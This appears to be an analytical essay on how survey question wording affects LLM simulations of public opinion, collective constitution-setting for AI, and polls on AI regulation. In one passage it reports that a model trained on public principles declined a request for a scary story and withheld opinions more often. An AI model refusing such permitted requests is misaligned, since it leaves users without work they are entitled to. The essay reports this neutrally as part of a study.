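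A bias towards the word "no" would also create the gap, and changing the order would not remove it. This bias is harder to dismiss because people with mild opinions seem to produce the human asymmetry in much the same way, by saying no to both questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates such causes into stance, position, word and verdict. Researchers need to separate the causes in a similar way before they can attribute the result of an experiment on "forbid" and "allow" to the verbs.

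### Newer models

There is little direct evidence on whether current models reproduce the two best-known gaps, and even less on whether they get the sizes right. Related tests show that wording still affects models' answers. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how a tag such as "right?" changes the share of "yes" answers in 106 models, including recent versions of Anthropic's Claude. Many answered "yes" less often with the tag.

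The size of this effect depended on the rest of the question. When the question named both options being compared, the tag lowered agreement by an average of 1.4 points, with significant falls in 14 models and significant rises in 12. When the question asked about sufficiency, the average fall was 17.0 points, with significant falls in 81 models and no significant rises.

The ranking of the models was more stable across wordings than the size of the effect. The models' tag effects correlated at 0.79 between the version that named both options and one that named only the option under test, and at 0.56 between that single-option version and the sufficiency version. Similarly, the ranking of countries in the "freedom" experiment was more stable than the percentages. Comparing models may therefore be safer than reporting how agreeable any one of them is, if all of them get the same question.

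Some models also answer differently when the method of asking changes. *Hidden Topics* (2026) used list experiments, in which respondents report how many statements on a list they approve of, but not which ones. Comparing lists with and without a sensitive statement gives an estimate of support for that statement. Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 approved of some statements in the list experiments that they had not approved of when asked directly. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave largely the same answers under both methods. This is evidence that a model can answer consistently, but the comparison covered only two methods and a few sensitive topics, so wording could still affect GPT-5's answers elsewhere.

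Researchers disagree about whether these sensitivities are human-like. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases*, extended the work of Tjuatja and colleagues. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that a 2025 extension of this kind, which used World Values Survey questions, found sensitivities that mirror human response biases. This conflicts with the 2023 results, but the studies used different models and questions, and may have used different standards for what counts as human-like. A model can show a familiar bias, such as favouring the last answer, without its answers shifting by the same amount as people's or on the same questions.

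Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models the task from a well-known survey experiment in which people judged how accurate claims seemed. Here too, the models reproduced several effects in the right direction, but the sizes varied from model to model and did not consistently match the human ones. This is a serious shortcoming for pollsters, who already expect "welfare" to get less support than "assistance to the poor" and need to know whether the gap will be 5 points or 50.

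Some researchers reword survey questions for the model so that its answers better match human responses. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) did this with questions from the American National Election Studies while trying to keep their meaning the same. However, the human percentages come from the original wording. People might have answered the reworded questions differently, in which case the apparent improvement is a closer match to percentages that no longer apply.

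### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,229 questions from Pew polls and the answers of 22 groups of Americans, defined by traits such as region, education and party. For each question and group, training reduced the quantity

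D = Σ p(a) × log[p(a) / m(a)],

where p(a) is the share of the group that gave answer a and m(a) is the probability that the model assigned to it. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the model gives little probability to an answer that many people chose.

Suh and colleagues then tested the models on the OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, none of them used in training. They calculated error as Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the other. On a question with two answers, a distance of 0.10 is an error of 10 percentage points. The table shows the average distances for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, along with two benchmarks.

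| | Pew questions | General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best result from a prompt alone | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning cut the error by 32% on the Pew questions and 40% on the General Social Survey questions. The General Social Survey result is more impressive because a different organization wrote those questions. Fine-tuning also reduced the error for groups missing from the training data, such as people under 30.

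The last row is the best score one could hope for, but it allows only for sampling error and takes the wording for granted. For many questions that is reasonable, but not for the one about welfare. In 2018 the shares answering "too little", "about right" and "too much" were 23.6%, 37.5% and 38.9% for "welfare", and 73.2%, 19.6% and 7.2% for "assistance to the poor". By the formula that Suh and colleagues give, which adds up the differences between cumulative shares, the distance between the two is

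|0.236 − 0.732| + |0.611 − 0.928| = 0.496 + 0.317 ≈ 0.81.

Dividing by two, so that the ends of the scale are 1 apart, gives 0.41, which is still about four times the fine-tuned model's average error.

If one of 133 questions asked about "welfare" and a model predicted the answers for "assistance to the poor", an error of 0.41 on that question would raise the average error by only 0.003. A model could therefore score well overall and still fail to predict the best-known wording effect in the survey.

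Suh and colleagues varied how the prompt described the group, but they did not test whether the model's predictions change correctly between two wordings of a question. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B had an error of 0.160 on the General Social Survey questions when the group appeared as the answer to an earlier question, and 0.247 when the prompt told the model to answer as a member of the group. The second error is worse than that from guessing an equal share for every answer.

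The models were also sometimes given questions worded differently from the ones people had answered. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o, another language model, tidy the texts with as few changes as possible. In one of their examples, an item from a list of things people might have "for spiritual purposes" became the question "Do you have a cross for spiritual purposes?" Such edits are probably harmless in most cases, but only an experiment with people could show whether they change the percentages.

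### Asking a model for the percentages

A cheaper method is to ask the model directly how a group would answer. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, did this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is less capable than newer ones. They compared its estimates with the answers of about 60,000 Americans to 84 policy questions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question.

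For comparison, they had the model answer 20 times as a single member of each group. It often gave the same answer all 20 times. Asking for the percentages came closer to the human distribution in 77.3% of the combinations. A simulated respondent may be useful for trying out follow-up questions, but combining many simulated answers can make a divided public look almost unanimous.

Gong and colleagues report an average Wasserstein distance of 0.090 with the direct method, which is probably not comparable with the slightly higher figure for the fine-tuned Llama model. They also report that the model's average answer was off by 0.147 of the scale's full length. A Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the difference between two averages measured on the same scale, so their 0.090 must be on a more compressed scale. On a question with two answers, an error of 0.147 would be almost 15 percentage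 points, as large as many of the well-known wording effects.

Gong and colleagues added reminders to the prompt, such as one that the distribution need not be symmetric, and these changed the average distance by 0.003 or less. The estimates can therefore withstand some changes in the instructions. However, Gong and colleagues did not vary the survey questions, so their results do not show whether a wording change such as replacing "welfare" with "assistance to the poor" would affect the estimates.

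### Models that may have read about the experiments

Textbooks, news articles and lecture notes describe Rugg's experiment and the welfare gap, so a model's training data may well include these descriptions. If the model produces a 21-point gap on speeches against democracy, it may be repeating a published result. The same problem can arise with ordinary poll results. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o mini's training data run to October 2023, seven months after the survey was published, and could include summaries of it.

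One way to check for memorization is to keep the structure of a famous question and change its subject. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) did this for question order by replacing a pair of American politicians with Tony Blair and Gordon Brown. If a model matched human responses only with the original names, that would suggest memorization. But the new question needs its own human data, because Britons may not have judged Blair and Brown as Americans judged the original pair.

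A stronger test would run split-ballot experiments with "forbid" and "allow" on perhaps 20 new topics and record the models' predictions before any results are published. The topics should include some where the gap between the two wordings is likely to be small, as it was for the communist speaker question in 1989. The models would also get versions with typing errors and with the answer options in reverse order, to measure how much irrelevant changes affect their predictions. If such changes shift a model's answers by 15 points, a 16-point difference between "forbid" and "allow" is little evidence that the model is responding to the choice of verb.

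The pattern across topics would then help explain why a model's predictions matched the human results. A model that had only memorised the old experiments should do well on those and poorly on the new ones. A model that had learned the general rule that "allow" attracts more opposition would predict a similar gap everywhere, and would be right on average but wrong about individual topics. Pollsters would learn something not already in the textbooks only from a model whose predicted gaps rose and fell with the human ones.

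Even that model would be forecasting. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes synthetic samples as "predictions, not measurements of public opinion". Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in making this distinction, but the distinction is sound. A good forecast of both percentages would help a pollster decide which wordings to test on people.

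## Turning public answers into value targets for AI

Even a good forecast of public opinion gives the public no say in how a model behaves, so some developers have asked people directly and turned their answers into value targets. These are statements, rules or distributions of answers that developers train or test an AI system to match. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, then trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) documents the process in enough detail to show where different wording could have changed the outcome.

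### Who wrote the statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population in age, gender, income and region. They had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without that background had often submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The results therefore describe people who already followed the subject.

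The consultation ran on Polis, an online platform where participants propose short statements and vote on one another's. To show what a suitable statement looked like, the researchers wrote 21 "seed statements", such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive." Participants contributed 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates and anything offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275.

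Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine of the 21 seeds are recognisable in the public's final list of 75 principles. Seven seeds were based on principles that Anthropic already used for Claude, and five of those appear in the public's list. People might have proposed similar rules anyway, but the public's list and Anthropic's share roughly half of their concepts, and the seeds could account for part of that overlap.

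The moderators also influenced the wording. They expanded "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users", which probably didn't change many votes. Removing duplicates could have mattered more. If one participant had written that a chatbot should forbid insults and another that it should not allow them, a moderator might reasonably have deleted either statement, leaving the public to vote only on the other.

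### Which statements passed

Participants responded to statements with "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure", casting 38,252 votes. Both the paper and Anthropic's earlier post, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), report an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. The 275 remaining statements received an average of at most 139 votes each.

Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how similarly they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus (GAC), the product of the shares agreeing in the two groups:

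GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B).

Multiplying the shares lets either group keep a statement out. If everyone in group A agrees but only 40% of group B does, the score is 0.40.

There was no obvious cutoff, so the researchers took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95, the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The last statement included scored 0.723, the score a statement gets if 85% of each group agrees with it.

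Many statements scored close to the cutoff. The median score was 0.70, equivalent to about 84% agreement in each group, so a statement with that score needed less than 2 more points of agreement in each group to enter the constitution. Adding "freedom" to a question about free speech raised Americans' support by more than that. Chance could also have decided whether some statements were included, since the standard error of a score near the cutoff is about 0.05 when 139 votes are split between the groups in proportion to their size.

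Acquiescence threatens this list less than one might expect, because if it had raised agreement equally for every statement, the same ones would still have ranked highest. But it would have made the public look more united than it was, and Huang and colleagues put some weight on that unity when they suggest that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides".

Part of the consensus probably comes from statements that named something good without mentioning a trade-off. The final list includes principles in favour of "the common good between humans" and "human autonomy". Two other statements ranked such values, one placing the common good over individual preferences and the other placing individual liberty over collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both groups. Huang and colleagues list these as examples of conflicting public statements, although the researchers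 had written both themselves as seed statements.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus only partly answers this objection, because it protects the two large groups that Polis found but not smaller groups within them. If a tenth of each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would still score 0.81 and pass comfortably.

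### From statements to principles

Anthropic trained the chatbot with Constitutional AI, in which a grader model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. These choices then serve as feedback for the chatbot. Each principle therefore has to be an instruction for choosing between responses. But people had voted on statements about what "the AI" should do, a form Anthropic thought would feel more natural to them, so the researchers had to reword every statement that passed.

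The rule on sexual harassment shows how far the wording could move.

| Stage | Who chose the words | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A participant | "Never sexually harass" |
| Statement put to the vote | The moderators | "The AI should never sexually harass users" |
| Principle used in training | The researchers | Choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users" |

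The public voted on a ban, but the grader received a principle for comparing two responses, so it has to prefer one even if both break the rule. The last version also has the grader consider how users would see the response, which was not part of the proposal. Supporters of the ban were not asked about the principle, though most would probably accept it.

Researchers also merged three statements against discrimination, encouraging racism, and saying racist or sexist things into a single principle that no participant had seen. They reduced ten statements about objectivity to four. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and said it was unsure whether it had made the right trade-off.

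Anthropic considered using the public's statements word for word by telling the grader to choose the response "most consistent with" each statement. It decided against this because the result would have differed in style from the constitution it knew worked. That was a sensible precaution for a first attempt, but it meant that the researchers trained the model on different wording from what people had voted on.

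A newer method, used in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), has a language model rephrase people's reasons for preferring a response, and their general statements of values, as principles that apply more widely. Many of the original reasons are too specific to use as they are. Automation makes the rephrasing easier to repeat, but the model can generalise a reason further than the person intended.

The wording of a principle can affect how the trained model behaves as well as how people vote on it. *C3AI* (2025) cites work by Sandipan Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control over behaviour.

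### What the trained model did

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one with the public's principles and one with Anthropic's own. They scored almost the same on tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4% correct) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The model trained on the public's principles relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test for social bias.

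Anthropic's post about the project reports no significant difference in harmlessness between the models, whereas Huang and colleagues report one that is only just significant. Their table labels the scores "harmfulness" but their text labels them "harmlessness", so it is unclear which model did better. Either way, the gap is small, since a difference of 22 Elo points means that raters would favour one model in about 53% of comparisons.

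The researchers also gave both models questions from opinion polls. The public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give opinions more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. A value target can be the rules the public endorses or the answers the public would give, and here training on the rules moved the model slightly away from the answers.

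One ambiguous principle was to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined, while the other model wrote one. People who did not want a scary AI may have been thinking of a menacing chatbot, not ghost stories. The researchers picked such prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples can't show how often this happened. They also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

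### Rugg's speeches under a 60% rule

The consultation did not randomly assign two wordings of the same rule, so it cannot show how much the wording changed the votes, but Rugg's figures from 1940 illustrate the risk. Suppose participants propose rules about speeches against democracy, and a developer adopts every rule that at least 60% of the public supports.

| Proposed rule: the speeches ... | Support, don't-knows left out | Support, everyone counted | Result |
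|---|---|---|---|
| should not be allowed | 75% | 62% | Passes |
| should be forbidden | 54% | 46% | Fails |
| should not be forbidden | 46% | 39% | Fails |
| should be allowed | 25% | 21% | Fails |

Only the first wording passes, although it is logically equivalent to the second. With the same public, a developer who received the first proposal would train the model to oppose such speeches, while one who received any of the others would have no rule on the subject.

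The example treats a "no" to Rugg's "allow" question as agreement that the speeches should not be allowed. In a real vote on statements, acquiescence could raise support for both restrictive rules. If the don't-knows are left out, an increase of 6 points would bring "should be forbidden" to 60%. A general tendency to agree can therefore change the result when the threshold is fixed, but not when the developer simply takes the most popular rules.

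The wording changes the outcome only when the threshold lies between the two percentages. Under the stricter cutoff in the Polis consultation, neither rule would pass, because 75% agreement in both groups gives a score of only 0.56. The risk that wording will change outcomes is greatest when many proposals fall close to the threshold, as they did in that consultation.

### Ranking responses instead of voting on rules

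In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible responses to prompts rather than vote on rules. The prompts were ones on which people might reasonably disagree. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave.

Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to represent different realistic opinions, and its GPT-4o model supplied the fourth. Participants were still reacting to wording, even though they didn't have to say whether a chatbot should "forbid" or "allow" anything. Someone might rank a tactful refusal above a clumsy answer without thinking that the chatbot ought to refuse. The ranking alone also would not show whether someone found all four responses unacceptable.

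To find out what the Model Spec implied, OpenAI had another model read it and rank the same responses. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% may overstate agreement with the document itself, because some of the agreement could come from the ranker's earlier training. OpenAI notes that this training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how the ranker read the rules. The rules are also open to interpretation. OpenAI's example is the rule that models should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could lead to different rankings depending on how one reads it.

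The wording of general rules came late in this process. In one procedure, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher wrote the proposals and a model judged whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated procedure missed.

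Both procedures tested the new wording on a model. People could still reject a sentence that makes a ranker agree with them if they read it. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants, and that it could establish what they wanted only by going back to them. Its staff then adopted, postponed or rejected the proposals in an internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included guidelines on political content.

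OpenAI could have asked people about rules. In February 2025 it had described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, mentions continued investment in methods like collective alignment, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a second round of the survey.

### Polls on regulating AI

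Developers and governments can also use ordinary polls, which have asked about AI regulation in many ways. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should strictly regulate AI. Fox News (2026) asked how urgent it was for the federal government to address regulation, and whether the priority should be protecting the public or promoting innovation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked about government regulation versus self-regulation by companies. An AP-NORC poll, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, asked about the speed of development.

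| Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. adults, April 2025 | Government should strictly regulate AI | 58% agree |
| U.S. registered voters, May 2026 | Urgency of addressing AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent |
| The same voters | Main priority for regulation | 80% protecting the public, 19% promoting innovation |
| U.S. adults, October 2026 | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
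| Likely voters in Georgia, October 2026 | More government regulation instead of self-regulation by companies | Nearly 70% in favour |

The 19-point difference between 58% and 77% is far too large to be sampling error, but it has too many possible causes to conclude that the word "strictly" put people off. The two polls were 13 months apart, and one covered all adults while the other covered registered voters. Companies also disclosed cyberattacks by AI agents during 2026, which may have changed opinions between the polls. The questions are also about different things, since someone can think that regulation is urgent and still prefer it to be light.

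About half of the adults in the October poll said it was highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, yet only 19% of the voters in May put innovation ahead of protecting the public. The same person could give both answers, because people in the October poll rated innovation on its own, while those in the May poll had to give something up for it. A developer looking for a value target would get very different guidance from the two figures.

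Comparisons between groups are no more consistent. Democrats were ahead of Republicans by 12 points on strict regulation, 21 points on government regulation in Georgia, and 6 points on protecting the public. Any of these gaps could depend on the wording, the subject or the sample.

The newspaper and television reports mostly paraphrase the questions, so readers can't see the exact wording. Fox News does warn that "question wording and order can influence results". To measure the effect, a pollster would have to run a split ballot with "strictly regulate" in one version and "regulate" in the other.

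### "Artificial intelligence" or "algorithm"

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, randomly varied the term they used for a system that makes or supports decisions. In the first of their two studies, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "robot". Participants rated properties such as the system's complexity and controllability, and whether it or a human would be better at tasks such as diagnosing illness.

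The second study gave 622 participants short scenarios from a well-known experiment in which a system assigned work, drew up schedules, hired people or evaluated employees. Only the term for the system varied. The term affected how people perceived the system, such as how complex it seemed, and how they evaluated it, such as how much they trusted it.

This is the most direct evidence that the word "AI" can itself influence answers, but it has limits. The first study tested ten terms with only about 40 people per term, so a comparison of any two terms would reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The experiments also did not measure opinions on whether the government should regulate these systems or what rules the systems should follow. A term that makes a system seem powerful might increase both trust in its abilities and demand for regulation.

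Langer and colleagues expected names to matter most when people know little else about a system. Participants in the Polis consultation were close to that situation, since they voted on what "the AI" should do without seeing examples of its behaviour. But they had all heard of chatbots, which may have made the name less influential. Only repeating the consultation with another term could show how much the name mattered.

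### What a better voting rule can fix

People disagree about what an AI model should do, so developers who collect their feedback need a way to combine it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Averaging the feedback is already a kind of voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one. Social choice theory can show which rules ignore minorities, reward tactical voting or give different results when someone proposes a near-copy of an existing option.

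This is a strong argument for choosing the rule openly. Group-aware consensus kept the larger opinion group from outvoting the smaller one, as it would have in a simple vote count. A good rule could also have reduced the need to merge duplicates by hand.

But the result of any voting rule depends on how the question is worded. A 60% rule gives opposite results for Rugg's two wordings, and the votes cannot show which wording was better. Giving each wording to half of the voters and pooling the answers does not solve the problem, because the result then depends on whether the don't-knows are counted. Average support for a ban is 64.5% without them, which passes, and 54% with them, which fails.

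The voting rule could take the wording into account. A developer might require at least 60% support under every wording tested, much as group-aware consensus requires support in both groups. The ban would then fail, because only 54% supported it when the word was "forbid". This is an improvement, but it works only if somebody thinks of the second wording and puts it to the public.

### Remedies and what they would cost

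Most proposals for dealing with wording effects come from research on older surveys. The two AI consultations used few of these proposals, and neither measured whether the ones it used made its results less dependent on wording.

| Remedy | In the two AI consultations | In older surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Ask in several wordings and report the range | Neither did this | Split ballots have revealed large gaps since 1940 |
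| Offer a balanced choice instead of a statement | Participants in the Polis vote agreed or disagreed with single statements | Balance avoids agreement with a one-sided statement, and short versions worked as well as long ones |
| Use rankings instead of percentages | OpenAI had people rank responses, but did not test other wordings of them | The order of countries was fairly stable, but the rank of welfare was not |
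| Let people deliberate first | Huang and colleagues recommend it for future work | It is unclear whether it makes wording effects smaller |

Testing several wordings is the most informative remedy, but it also requires the most votes. Suppose a rule gets 85% agreement in one wording and 80% in another, a difference that would have mattered in the Polis vote. Researchers would need about 900 votes on each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. At that rate, all 38,252 votes in that consultation would have covered only 21 rules. It makes more sense to test the proposals close to the cutoff and those with the greatest consequences for the model.

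Requiring a rule to pass in every wording also has a drawback, because more proposals would fail. Where the public supplies no rule, the developer's own choices or the model's earlier training determine how the model behaves. A developer could avoid this by publishing that support for a ban ranges from 54% to 75% depending on the wording, then saying which rule it adopted and why.

Balanced choices would be easy to add, and they would have changed the Polis consultation more than any other remedy here. For example, people would have had to choose whether a chatbot should give a frank answer or spare someone's feelings, instead of agreeing that it should be honest and also that it should be kind. The answers would have shown less consensus, but they would have helped determine what the model should do when two principles conflict, which Huang and colleagues left to the model.

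Rankings protect against influences that affect every option equally, but not against wording that favours one option, as "assistance to the poor" does in lists of spending priorities. OpenAI's participants also compared responses without having to weigh wider consequences. They could favour permitting erotica, for instance, without considering the safety of children. Deliberation might bring up such considerations, though the moderators would have to decide which ones to present and how to phrase them.

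Both projects also skipped the simpler step of showing people the final text. Anthropic could have asked a new sample to vote on the 75 principles, randomly assigning half the votes to the wording used in training and half to the statements behind it. With as many votes as in the original consultation, each version of a principle would have received about 255, enough to detect a 9-point gap in support 80% of the time. Smaller gaps would often have been missed, but Anthropic would probably have noticed before training if a principle had lost much of its support in the rewriting.
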